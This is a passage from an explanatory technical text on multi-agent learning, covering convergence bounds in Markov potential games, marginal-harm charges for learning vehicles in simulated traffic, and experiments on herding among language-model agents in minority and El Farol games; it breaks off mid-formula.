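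Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the game stays in its current state if the picks match and changes state if they differ. In the state that rewards agent 1, agent 1 wants to match and agent 2 wants to differ. If agent 1 always picks the same action there, agent 2 can pick the opposite and leave, so no pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues proved that every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium, so this game cannot be a Markov potential game.

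Shared preferences over states don't guarantee a potential either. In another example from Leonardos and colleagues, two agents stay in a state with rewards only if both choose the same particular action, and otherwise move permanently to a state with no rewards. Each agent's policy affects how long the other keeps receiving rewards, so the game has no exact potential. It still has a weaker, "ordinal" potential. When one agent changes its policy, this potential changes in the same direction as that agent's value, but not by the same amount. Policy gradient learning still converges eventually in such games if the potential is smooth, but Leonardos and colleagues could not prove how fast. Conversely, a game can have a potential overall even though one of its states is pure conflict, for instance if the next state gives each agent the reward its opponent has just received.

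Leonardos and colleagues give two conditions under which the potentials in separate states combine into a single potential for the whole game. One is that the agents' actions don't affect which state comes next. This holds for changes between day and night, but not for a corridor that the robots can block.

The other allows actions to change the state, but changing an agent's policy must not change the discounted total of the part of its payoff outside the common function. Under a shared harm penalty, that part is minus the other agents' task rewards, so the condition amounts to the requirement in the derivation above. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a further case, in which each reward splits into a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the actions, and the next state does not depend on the current one.

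A designer who controls the rewards can avoid these conditions by paying every agent the same amount, the sum of all task rewards minus the penalty. The common value is then a potential, no matter how the actions change the state. In the shelf example, the loading robot would no longer gain by pushing the delivery robot onto the detour. But every robot's reward would then also contain the noise from all the other robots' tasks.

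### How small the steps must be

A potential helps simultaneous learners only if their steps are small enough. Leonardos and colleagues studied independent policy gradient, in which each agent uses only its own rewards and view of the state to shift its action probabilities in the direction that raises its own value fastest. The slope of each agent's value with respect to its own policy equals the slope of the potential Φ with respect to that policy, so when all the agents update together, they take one joint step uphill on Φ.

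The remaining danger is overshoot, so the proof limits how sharply Φ can curve. Let A be the largest number of actions available to any agent. If every payoff lies between −1 and 1, the slope changes by at most 2NγA/(1 − γ)³ per unit change in the joint policy. The theorem sets the step size to the inverse of this limit:

η = (1 − γ)³/(2γAN).

With γ = 0.9, four actions and ten agents, the step is about 0.000014. With 100 agents it is about 0.0000014. The step falls in proportion to 1/N, as in the running example when the designer holds the loop gain fixed. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles how far ahead the agents plan but cuts the step by a factor of more than eight.

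The theorem guarantees that, within a known number of rounds, the agents reach a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own policy. The number of rounds grows with 1/ε². For ten agents, two states, ε = 0.1 and the other values above, it exceeds 11 billion, even if the largest value of Φ is 1 and every policy visits the states equally often. Agents that estimate their slopes from experience need even smaller steps, about 6 × 10^−12 in this case.

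These step sizes are sufficient but not necessary, because they must work in the worst game with the given number of agents, actions and discount factor, and most games curve much less. The largest step the theorem permits can also change when the agents' incentives do not. In the earlier corridor example, 25 robots can each earn a reward of 10 by entering, and the harm is n²/2 when n robots enter. Payoffs under the full penalty reach a magnitude of about 300, so the designer must divide them by 300 before applying the theorem. Under a marginal-harm charge they reach only about 15, so the theorem permits a step about 20 times larger, although the robots have the same reasons to enter or stay out.

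### Clearing a crowd in simulation

Leonardos and colleagues tested a game in which eight agents each choose one of four facilities. Each agent's reward is a weight for its facility multiplied by the number of agents there, and all of them prefer the same facility. If more than four agents choose the same facility, the game moves from a "safe" state to a "distancing" state, where every agent's reward is lower by a large fixed amount. The game returns to the safe state only when no facility has more than two agents.

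With γ = 0.99, the theorem's step size is about 0.000000016. The agents used 0.0001, more than 6,000 times as large, and still converged in all ten runs. They learned to gather in two groups of four at the two best facilities in the safe state, and to spread out two to a facility in the distancing state. They also converged, and did so faster, when each agent had its own random step size between 0.00005 and 0.0005. The theorem's step size was therefore far smaller than this game required, though the agents no longer converged consistently at 0.001.

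The result also held in some variations of the game. Sixteen agents with five facilities converged at 0.0001, although some runs took longer. Eight agents also converged at 0.0001 when the state sometimes changed at random, but with more randomness they stayed near an equilibrium for a long time before reaching it.

In the ordinary policy gradient, the update for each state is proportional to how often the agents visit it, so a group that rarely blocks a corridor is slow to learn how to clear one. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) removes this weighting from the learning rule, so agents update every state according to the long-run value of each action there.

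They used the same eight agents and four facilities but made it easier to return to safety, requiring only that no more than half the agents choose the same facility. Their agents converged with steps of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005, while the ordinary gradient failed at 0.001. The difference in step size overstates the improvement, because the ordinary gradient contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, and the new rule drops it. According to the formulas, a step of 0.005 under the new rule changes the policy in a constantly visited state only as much as a step of 0.00005 under the old one.

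Both methods slowed down in runs that almost always began in the same state, but Ding and colleagues' method was much less sensitive to the choice of starting state. This is a better argument for the new rule, and the lower sensitivity matters for harm that is rare but lasting. However, these comparisons used only three random seeds.

### Natural gradients and larger groups

Ordinary policy gradient can also learn slowly when an agent has almost stopped using a good action. Natural policy gradient corrects for this by rescaling the gradient. With a common way of representing policies, it amounts to running multiplicative weights separately in every state, with each action's long-run advantage as its payoff.

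Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, proved that the policies themselves converge to an equilibrium if the step stays below

(1 − γ)³/(27N²A²M).

M measures how much more often one joint policy can visit a state than another, and is at least 1. Fox and colleagues stress that the step size must be small, despite the word "always" in their title, because multiplicative weights can become chaotic even in games with a single state. In simulated routing and congestion games, agents using their rule learned faster than agents using the ordinary gradient.

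The permitted step falls with the square of the number of agents, although this may reflect the method of proof more than the behaviour of the agents. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, found a much looser limit for one-shot potential games. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the potential rises every round as long as the step is below 1/√N. The table compares the limits for γ = 0.9, A = 4 and M = 1:

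| Result | Step for 10 agents | Step for 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient (Leonardos and colleagues) | 1.4 × 10^−5 | 1.4 × 10^−6 |
| Unweighted updates, all agents paid alike (Ding and colleagues) | 1.25 × 10^−3 | 1.25 × 10^−4 |
| Natural gradient (Fox and colleagues) | 2.3 × 10^−8 | 2.3 × 10^−10 |
| Natural gradient, one-shot games (Sun and colleagues) | 0.32 | 0.1 |

The rules use different units for the step, so it is more useful to compare values within a row than between rows. With ten times as many agents, the step shrinks by factors of 10, 10, 100 and about 3 for the four rules, in order.

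Sun and colleagues also showed that, after an initial period, the number of rounds needed grows with √N and 1/ε, whereas most earlier bounds grew with N and 1/ε². They extended this faster rate to games with states. Their bound also grows when agents rarely choose their best action, or when that action is only slightly better than the next best. In a one-shot game with 100 agents and a largest potential of 1, where the probability of choosing the best action and its advantage over the next best are both 0.1, it takes about 40,000 rounds to guarantee an average possible gain below 0.1. A harm penalty can easily reduce that advantage, because near equilibrium it often leaves agents almost indifferent between the corridor and the detour.

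### Games that nearly have a potential

When there is no exact potential, an approximate one may be enough. In a Markov α-potential game, the change in an agent's value when it switches policy alone may differ from the change in Φ by up to α. If no agent can raise Φ by switching alone, then none can gain more than α by doing so, as with the common function that NePPO learns. In the shelf table, the sum of the four changes differs from zero by 2. Spreading this error evenly over the four switches gives a function that is wrong by 0.5 per switch, so α is 0.5 for the policies shown.

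*The Oversight Game* (2025), which studies how to balance an AI agent's safety and autonomy, uses this relaxed definition for one of its results. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) covers both learning in episodes and continuous learning in which agents update at different times, with applications to congestion games that have states. Nash regret is the largest gain any agent could make by changing its policy alone, averaged over the rounds. Low Nash regret means the agents spend most of their time near an equilibrium, which low ordinary regret doesn't guarantee.

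### A shared cap without a coordinator

A designer may want to cap the discounted harm instead of pricing it. An adjustable penalty rate can oscillate, and with several agents, even a rate that settles may not lead to the desired equilibrium. In a single-agent problem, some penalty rate always leads to the best policy under the cap. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) cites an earlier proof that this can fail in a game. The earlier remedy was to let agents update one at a time, which requires someone to organise the turns.

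Jordan and colleagues' method lets all the agents update together and uses no penalty rate. In each round, every agent estimates the group's harm from a harm signal they all observe. If the estimate is safely below the cap, the agent takes a step that improves its own reward. Otherwise, it takes a step that reduces the harm. A pull towards an earlier joint policy keeps the group from moving too far. After a batch of rounds, the agents adopt one of the recent policies that met the cap and start again.

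They proved that this reaches an approximate equilibrium under the cap, meaning that no agent can gain more than ε by switching to another policy that respects the cap. The number of rounds grows with 1/ε⁴ when agents know their slopes exactly. When they must estimate their slopes, the amount of experience needed grows with 1/ε⁷, so halving ε multiplies it by 128. Jordan and colleagues cite a bound by Ding and colleagues for games without a cap, where the experience needed grows with 1/ε⁵ and halving ε multiplies it by 32.

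The proof makes strong assumptions. The agents must start with a policy that keeps harm strictly below the cap, and near any such policy there must be another that stays below the cap by some margin. All the agents must run the same algorithm, observe the same cost, and make the same random choice of which recent policy to adopt. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that using the same algorithm may count as implicit coordination. This matters for robots from competing firms, but hardly for a fleet with one owner, who could install the algorithm and a shared random seed.

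The experiments tested the method with two, four and eight simulated factories. A clean factory earns 2 per round and a dirty one earns 4. If any factory is dirty, the next round is polluted, and every factory pays a tax of 4. Without a cap, a sufficiently patient factory stays clean if all the others do, because the later tax outweighs the extra 2 from being dirty. But if any other factory is dirty, the tax will come anyway, so being dirty is better. All-clean and all-dirty are therefore both equilibria, although the factories earn 2 per round in the first and almost nothing in the second.

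In the first simulation, the factories converged to an equilibrium that approximately met the cap. The cap limited how often factories could choose clean production, to represent a minimum level of output, so the simulation did not test a cap on pollution. In a second simulation, electricity producers kept their total supply within a limit on average. A designer who needs to prevent every jam would also have to cap the worst rounds, because a limit on the average allows some rounds to exceed it.

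## What do experiments with learning vehicles show?

Many of the guarantees so far require very small steps or agents that know their incentives exactly, and standard learning algorithms usually meet neither condition. A research group in Kraków has tested several of these algorithms on simulated cars that learn which route to take. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator they used. Every simulated day, each driver picks a route, a detailed traffic model calculates the travel times, and the drivers learn from them. At first, all the drivers are simulated humans. Once their choices stabilise, the researchers replace some of them with learning vehicles, which differ only in how they choose routes. After training, the vehicles stop learning and the researchers measure travel times over a final run of test days.

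### Ten learners on two routes

Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic*, began with 22 drivers and two routes. Cars on the short route must give way where it meets the long one. Trips average 53.1 seconds if everyone takes the short route and 65.9 seconds if everyone takes the long one. Both outcomes are equilibria. Starting from the faster equilibrium, the researchers replaced ten drivers with learning vehicles, each rewarded only for shortening its own trip.

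A single learning vehicle found the short route with every algorithm they tried. With ten learning at once, five of the seven algorithms had still not found it after 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years of daily commuting. The table gives average trip times in seconds on the test days:

| Algorithm | Learning vehicles | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (limited policy changes, shared training) | 57.4 | 51.2 | 54.0 |
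| IPPO (limited policy changes, separate training) | 59.1 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| QMIX (Q-learning for a team) | 67.9 | 66.2 | 67.0 |
| VDN (a simpler team version) | 69.1 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| IQL (separate Q-learning) | 68.7 | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| MASAC (rewards varied choices, shared training) | 69.3 | 70.1 | 69.7 |
| ISAC (rewards varied choices, separate training) | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.8 |

Under the five unsuccessful algorithms, the learning vehicles stayed split roughly evenly between the routes. On average, everyone was worse off than if all 22 had taken the long route. In smaller fleets, the first failures appeared with three to five learners, and IQL and ISAC were already failing with four.

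The learners disturb each other because of the give-way rule. In one joint choice that the group later examined, a learning vehicle on the long route delayed another on the short route by 21 seconds. A vehicle that experiments with the long route therefore slows the others on the short route, and they may then try the long route too.

Small steps alone did not prevent this, since ISAC and MASAC used the same learning rate, 0.00001, as the two successful algorithms, MAPPO and IPPO. But all five unsuccessful algorithms reuse a memory of 1,600 past experiences, while MAPPO and IPPO learn only from recent ones. Old experiences reflect how the other vehicles used to behave, so they may mislead much as a late penalty does. Psarou and colleagues partly share this explanation. They attribute ISAC's and MASAC's difficulties to learning from old data with neural networks, but suggest that QMIX and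 VDN failed because they are designed for teams.

The successful algorithms also depended on the human drivers keeping to their routes. When each human driver had a 10% chance of changing route, the average trip time rose from 54.0 to 72.3 seconds with MAPPO and from 57.4 to 70.1 seconds with IPPO. Putting all ten vehicles under central control sped up learning in some cases, but when the group started at the better equilibrium, the average trip still took 75.2 seconds.

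### Adding a marginal-harm charge

In a follow-up, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, charged each learning vehicle for the delay it caused. To compute the charge, they simulate a day, remove one vehicle, and run the same day again with every other vehicle on the same route. The change in the others' travel times is the delay that the vehicle caused. They repeat this for each learning vehicle, so ten learners require ten extra runs for each joint choice. This is a marginal-harm charge, or difference reward, with one modification. If vehicle i delays vehicle k by d_k seconds, its payoff is

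−(its own travel time) − β Σ_k tanh(d_k).

The function tanh keeps each term between −1 and 1, and β sets the weight of the charge.

The charge greatly improved the results on the two-route network. These are average trip times in seconds for learning vehicles and human drivers, in that order, when identical choices always produce identical traffic:

| Algorithm | No charge | Charged for delay to everyone |
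|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 and 65.1 | 57.9 and 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 and 64.4 | 57.7 and 51.1 |
| Deep Q-learning | 64.1 and 70.3 | 59.2 and 51.7 |

UCB (upper confidence bound) records each route's average payoff and adds a bonus for routes it has rarely tried. The results were similar when traffic varied at random, and when the charge covered only delay to other learning vehicles.

With the charge, vehicles using UCB or MAPPO came close to the best outcome after as few as 100 days. MAPPO had reached almost the same travel times without a charge in the earlier experiment, but only after thousands of days, so the charge mainly sped up its learning. The charge may have done more for Q-learning, which never settled in the earlier experiment, although the two experiments used different settings.

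A larger weight β helped up to a point. UCB converged after about 300 days with β = 10, and sooner with β = 100 or 200. Raising β from 10 to 100 did not noticeably improve MAPPO. Deep Q-learning converged after about 400 days at every weight tested except the smallest, 0.3. The main experiments used β = 200, so delaying one other vehicle by three seconds counted against a learner about as much as adding 200 seconds to its own trip.

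A charge this heavy would normally risk overshoot because it raises the loop gain. The two-route network could not show this, because the best outcome there puts every vehicle on the short route, and no more can join after that. The short route also becomes more attractive as more vehicles take it, since there are fewer cars to give way to. The same charge could still cause overshoot on roads where the traffic has to split.

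### Does the charge change the equilibrium?

Psarou and colleagues wanted the charge to speed up learning without changing the game's equilibria. They went through all 1,024 joint choices of the ten vehicles and checked whether any vehicle could gain by switching alone. Without a charge, the only equilibrium had every vehicle on the short route, and the same was true for the positive weights they tested, up to 100. (The human drivers stay on the short route here, which is why the equilibrium on the long route is missing.)

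They also give a more general argument. Suppose that switching routes makes a vehicle's own trip longer by δ and increases the charged delay to others by D. Its payoff falls by

δ + βD.

If δ is positive and D is not negative, the switch is bad whatever the weight. Psarou and colleagues call this condition "aligned externality", meaning that what is good for a driver is never bad for the others overall.

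Ordinary congestion often violates this condition. Suppose a detour adds 10 seconds to a driver's trip but saves other drivers 40 seconds in total. Under a charge without tanh, the driver would take the detour once β exceeded 0.25, and the equilibrium could change. A designer usually wants that change, because a charge that does not change the equilibrium can help agents reach it but cannot reduce the harm there.

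The tanh function causes a separate problem because it gives a 3-second delay almost the same weight as a 20-second one, so the charge comes close to counting how many vehicles are delayed. Suppose one route delays a single vehicle by 20 seconds and another delays three vehicles by 2 seconds each. The charge is about 1.0β on the first route and 2.9β on the second, so it steers the driver towards the first, which causes more than three times as much delay. The charge also no longer guarantees the exact potential that a marginal-harm charge normally provides.

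### Saint-Arnoult

Psarou and colleagues also tested the charge on the road network of Saint-Arnoult, a small French town, where the best outcome for the group differs from the selfish equilibrium. There were 111 travellers with three routes each, and ten of them became learning vehicles. The vehicles trained with UCB for 300 days and β = 0.3. These are total travel times in seconds, with the spread between repeated runs in brackets:

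| Reward | All 111 travellers | Ten learning vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only | 27,493.9 (15.6) | 1,855.1 (2.6) |
| Plus charge for delay to learning vehicles | 27,494.8 (3.0) | 1,851.3 (1.6) |
| Plus charge for delay to everyone | 27,488.8 (0.7) | 1,847.9 (3.4) |

Total delay was 5 seconds lower, or about 0.05 seconds per traveller, when the learners were charged for delay to everyone. The spread among the selfish runs was three times as large, so this difference is not good evidence that the charge reduced delay. When the learners were charged only for delay to their own group, the total was about a second higher than with no charge, although the caption to the original table says both charges improved it.

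The learning vehicles' own total fell by 7 seconds, which is more than the spread, but most of that came from one vehicle, whose trip shortened from 400 to 393 seconds. The other 101 travellers, whose total is the overall total minus the learners' total, were together about 2 seconds slower under the charge for delay to everyone, which is also too small a difference to mean much.

### When the fastest road is good enough

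Saint-Arnoult may simply have too little traffic for the charge to matter. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *URB*, a benchmark for learning vehicles, compared four algorithms with two very simple rules on three road networks. One rule picks a route at random, and the other always takes the route that would be fastest on empty roads. Learning vehicles made up 40% of the traffic and trained for 6,000 days without a marginal-harm charge. Their average trip times, in minutes, were:

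| | Saint-Arnoult (222 drivers) | Provins (523) | Ingolstadt (1,035) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers before the change | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| Fastest empty route | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| QMIX | 3.12 | 3.14 | 4.55 |
| IPPO | 3.34 | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| MAPPO | 3.43 | 3.03 | 4.81 |
| IQL | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.80 |
| Random route | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |

These are the best of three runs, yet many of the results are close to those of choosing routes at random. In Saint-Arnoult, none of the algorithms did better than always taking the route that is fastest without traffic, even when learning vehicles replaced every driver. The town is a weak test of whether agents can spread out, because everyone can take the fastest road without causing a jam. Ingolstadt is a better test, because vehicles following the same rule there took longer than the average driver had before.

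### Learning to spread out

In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) tested a marginal-harm charge in Ingolstadt and Provins. They dropped the tanh function and charged each vehicle β times the total delay it caused. Each vehicle chose among four routes and trained for 10,000 days with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method.

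In Ingolstadt, with 40% learning vehicles and no charge, the learners' trips became 3.74% shorter than before their introduction, while the human drivers' trips became 1.66% longer. A charge with β = 0.1 cut the human drivers' loss to 1.06%, an improvement about three times the spread between runs. The average gain for everyone rose from 0.50% to 0.88%, but with a spread of about 0.4 points. The learners' own gain rose by only 0.05 points, with a spread of more than 0.7, so the evidence that the charge also benefits them is weak. Psarou and colleagues report, however, that the effect was consistent across their three replications.

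With β = 0.2, the human drivers did slightly better still, but the gain for everyone fell by about half a point. Travel times worsened further at β = 0.5 in Ingolstadt and at β = 1 in Provins.

This is surprising because, at β = 1, the negative of total travel time is a potential for the learners. The human drivers in these experiments choose routes with fixed probabilities, so the learners' best joint choice is an equilibrium, and no selfish outcome can have a lower expected total travel time. If the total is worse, the learners must have settled at a worse equilibrium or not reached one.

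Noise and overshoot are both plausible causes. The charge adds up changes in the travel times of more than a thousand vehicles, so with a large weight, noise in the charge could easily outweigh a driver's own travel time. Averaging the charge over several simulated versions of each day would reduce the noise without lowering the loop gain, which could help distinguish the two explanations.

A shared penalty did worse in an earlier experiment. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) replaced 377 of 1,200 drivers in a simulated Hungarian town with vehicles using deep Q-learning. When each vehicle optimized only its own trip, average travel time for everyone improved by 0.96%. Average travel time got 7.06% worse when each vehicle instead optimized only the average trip of everyone travelling within five minutes of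 it, and the learning vehicles' own trips became 23% longer. One vehicle has little effect on such an average, so this looks like the credit assignment problem again. Giving equal weight to a vehicle's own trip and the average trip improved travel time by 0.87%, which was no better than optimizing its own trip alone.

### Cheaper charges and partial charges

Rerunning the simulation for every vehicle takes a lot of computation. In Ingolstadt, 414 learners training for 10,000 days needed 4.14 million extra runs. Psarou and colleagues cut this to about 2.46 million by applying the penalty only to the 40% of learners whose route choices seemed to affect total travel time the most. The average gain for everyone was 0.76%, compared with 0.88% when all the learners were penalized. But the penalized vehicles gained 3.30%, while the other learners gained 4.10%, so rival fleet owners might each prefer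 that the penalty apply to someone else's vehicles.

Road tolls can avoid the reruns if the designer knows how delay rises with traffic on each road. *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice* (Ramos, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) combined Q-learning with marginal-cost tolls, so that each driver learns from its travel time plus the toll. Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues extended the method to drivers who value time and money differently, and added a mechanism to make them report those preferences truthfully. They found that the extended method minimised congestion on realistic road networks. This result is more encouraging than those from Ingolstadt, but the tolls rely on a formula for each road's delay, whereas the Kraków group's simulator follows individual cars through junctions.

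Human drivers who keep adapting could undo some of the benefit of a partial charge. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) studies traffic in which some vehicles are altruistic, taking full account of the delay they cause, and the rest are selfish. It derives conditions under which the altruistic vehicles lower total travel time, raise it or make no difference. Travel time can rise because selfish drivers respond to the space that the altruistic vehicles leave. This can't explain the poor results at high weights in Ingolstadt, where the human drivers did not respond, but it could add to the problem in a real city.

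### Slow learning, failure and cycling

MAPPO learned slowly on the two-route network but eventually found the short route. Even so, over about 8,100 days, the average human driver lost some 12 hours with MAPPO and 13 with IPPO, compared with 33 to 36 hours under the algorithms that never settled.

QMIX's results in the URB benchmark look more like a failure to converge, since extending training from 6,000 to 20,000 days did not make it more effective. Its performance also jumped abruptly. Akman and colleagues link these jumps to earlier findings that a change in how QMIX combines the agents' values can make all the agents change their expectations at once. Such jumps resemble overshoot but need not form a cycle.

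None of these experiments demonstrates sustained cycling, and the published measurements could easily have missed it. In the February 2025 experiment, policies changed once every 40 days. The plotted curves average several runs and show only every tenth day, smoothed over ten points. If all the vehicles switched routes at every update, the pattern would repeat every 80 days and the smoothing would hide most of it. The policies no longer change during the test days, so those days can't show cycling driven by learning either.

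The unsmoothed number of vehicles on each route during training would be more informative. If ten learners choose independently and at random between two routes, the number on the short route has a standard deviation of about 1.6. If all ten switch back and forth together, the standard deviation is 5, although the average is five vehicles in both cases.

The simulated human drivers also all learn at once, and they do settle. But Akman and colleagues note that many settings of their more complex human models gave unstable results, so they chose a simpler model for URB. In that model, a driver moves its estimate of a route's travel time only a fifth of the way towards the time of the latest trip, which reduces the loop gain as smoothing does for other learners.

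## Do agents built on language models spread out or move together?

The agents in a fleet may all be copies of one language model. Given the same report of a jammed corridor, the copies may well reason alike and all choose the detour, so their corrections add up. Agents with different habits would partly offset one another, because some would leave the corridor while others stayed.

Even moderate similarity matters in a large group. Suppose 25 robots each enter a corridor with probability 0.4, so that ten enter on average. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for the variance of the number that enter:

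Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Here p is the probability of entering and ρ is the correlation between any two robots' choices. The variance is 6 if the robots choose independently and 42 if ρ is 0.25. If the harm is n²/2 when n robots enter, this raises the mean harm from 53 to 71, although the average number of robots in the corridor hasn't changed.

These agents can adapt through training, which changes the model's weights, or through context, where the model stays fixed and the agent responds to a record of earlier rounds in its prompt. Most experiments so far involve only context, so they have no step size for the designer to set directly.

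### Games in which the crowd is the penalty

In the El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur introduced in 1994, people decide at the same time whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if it isn't too full. Wolpert and colleagues used a variant to test difference rewards. In the simpler minority game, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang published in 1997, an odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win.

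Neither game has an explicit harm charge. Players instead lose when too many others make the same choice, which is an imperfect substitute. A marginal-harm charge usually grows with the crowd, whereas the usual minority game takes one point from each player on the fuller side, whether the split is 6–5 or 11–0. But both are congestion games, so players who revised their choices one at a time would settle.

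### Stronger and weaker models in one group

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) ran the minority game with 11 agents, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the winning sides of the last three rounds and its own choices and scores, but not which models the others used. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the analysis covers the last 50.

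The question was how the stronger model's advantage changes as more agents use it. Suppose the recent history makes each weaker agent favour one side slightly, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, while each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability q. If stronger agents make up a share f of the group, the weaker agents' average pull towards their favoured side is 2ε(1 − f), and the stronger agents' pull away from it is (2q − 1)f. The two balance at

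f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1).

The stronger agents tend to be on the less crowded side when their share of the group is below f*, but above f* they crowd that side themselves. Chong and colleagues estimated ε as 0.039 from groups with only weaker agents, and q as 0.737 from groups with one stronger agent. This makes f* equal to 0.078/(0.078 + 0.474), or about 0.14, which is between one and two agents out of 11.

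Above the threshold, the stronger agents could still do well by dividing themselves between the two sides. The table shows their average points per round minus those of the weaker agents:

| Stronger agents | Share of group | Measured advantage | Predicted if they herd | Predicted if they divide up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 18% | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 27% | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
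| 6 | 55% | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The measurements fit herding much better, and at a share of 55%, or six agents out of 11, the advantage became a clear loss. Those six are a majority, so they lose whenever they all agree. Chong and colleagues calculated a similar loss, 0.28, for agents that merely share a rule unrelated to the others' behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the stronger agents had worked out what the weaker ones would do.

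Using copies of the same model is not enough to make agents herd. In these mixed groups, the correlation between two stronger agents' choices was between 0.22 and 0.25, but it was almost zero for the weaker agents, which were also copies of one model.

A designer would care more about crowding than about which model wins. At best, five agents win and six lose each round, an average loss of 0.09 per agent. Agents choosing by independent coin flips would lose about 0.25. Groups of only weaker agents lost 0.26, but groups of only stronger agents lost 0.40.

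Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number in each round, which it could use or ignore. The correlation between stronger agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups with six, but hardly changed in groups with three. The stronger agents did not regain their advantage. In groups with six, they still did worse than the weaker agents by 0.24, and a lone stronger agent lost its small lead.

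One reason may be that the stronger agents followed the number in few of their choices, perhaps a sixth. According to the model's formula for large groups, stronger agents with a 55% share would have to flip a coin in more than 86% of rounds to keep an advantage. The numbers may still have reduced crowding. With six stronger agents, the variance of the difference between the two sides fell from 1.60 to 1.06 times the coin-flip level, though the 1.06 figure comes from a single run.

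A pilot this small can show that copies herd in one setting, but it can't locate the threshold precisely. It used one pair of models and one prompt, with one to three runs per condition. The predicted threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25, and the lone stronger agent's lead of 0.11 is smaller than its standard error of 0.13. The reversal has better support because it appeared in both runs with six stronger agents, with values of −0.25 and −0.41.

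### Too many requests

Mori and Johnson ran 43 El Farol experiments with three or four agents and a resource that could serve one or two of them. An agent that requested a unit won if total requests stayed within capacity, and an agent that held back won if requests exceeded capacity. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller models in 53.8%. If each agent had independently made a request with probability 1/2, average demand would have matched capacity and the resource would have been overloaded in 31.25% of rounds.

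Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents reasoned alike, but the larger models must also have asked too often. Overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds, and each takes at least three requests, so the average was at least 2.175 requests per round, above the capacity of two. In runs with three agents and a capacity of one, the agents' choices were nearly uncorrelated, yet the overload rate ranged from 25% when prompts described the agents as cautious to 89% when they described them as optimistic.

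The payoffs also encourage overload. If all four agents make requests with the same probability, the equilibrium probability is about 65%, which overloads the resource in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to this equilibrium. Having each agent request with 50% probability is a sensible target for a designer, but self-interested agents would not stick to it.

Larger models did worse, but this is weak evidence that their size was the cause. As Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs may also have differed in the agents' personality prompts and in how the researchers added randomness. The groups had only three or four agents, so the results are also weak evidence of how a fleet of 25 would behave.

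### How the agents see the past

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose between two equally good routes for 40 rounds. Each route gets worse as more agents take it, so the game has a potential function, and at equilibrium nine agents take each route. In a sample history, the agents overshot this even split. Thirteen took one route, 17 took the other in the next round, and 14 took the first in the round after that.

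The way the prompt presented earlier rounds strongly affected how evenly the agents split between the two routes. When agents saw a full transcript, including their own earlier replies, only about 15% of them took the quieter route on average. When they saw a summary of each round, about 40% did, and they changed routes less often. If each agent had flipped a coin independently, about 41% would have taken the quieter route. The summaries therefore seem to have stopped the agents from moving together, but not to have reliably led them to an even split.

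Goodyear and colleagues suggest that full transcripts make the agents short-sighted. If so, a summary may work somewhat like the memory in joint fictitious play, by giving the latest round less weight. Agents also switched less when they saw only their own past choices.

Some prompts gave agents a summary of how much better the best route would have been, instead of their own payoff. This helped mainly in a second network with a shortcut, where on average more than 17 of the 18 agents given these summaries took the shortcut. That is close to the equilibrium, in which each agent pays 360, compared with 300 if there were no shortcut, so steadier behaviour isn't always less harmful.

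Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, used one agent to represent each group of travellers, and that agent kept a probability for each route. When the language model set the new probabilities itself, traffic remained unstable. When the model only chose which routes to use more, and a fixed formula adjusted the probabilities in ever smaller steps, traffic settled near equilibrium on all three networks tested. Every traveller in a group used the same probabilities, so stability did not depend on differences in how travellers learned.

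In a toll scenario, Sun and Li found that adding an inferior toll road drew travellers towards the original one. The effect of a charge on language-model agents may therefore depend on which other options the prompt lists.

### When everyone can do the same thing

Language-model agents can also hold back together. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested Gemini Pro agents that bid for shares of a resource, and others that played a Cournot game, in which each agent chooses how much to produce. In the Cournot game, agent i receives

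b·x_i − x_i·S,

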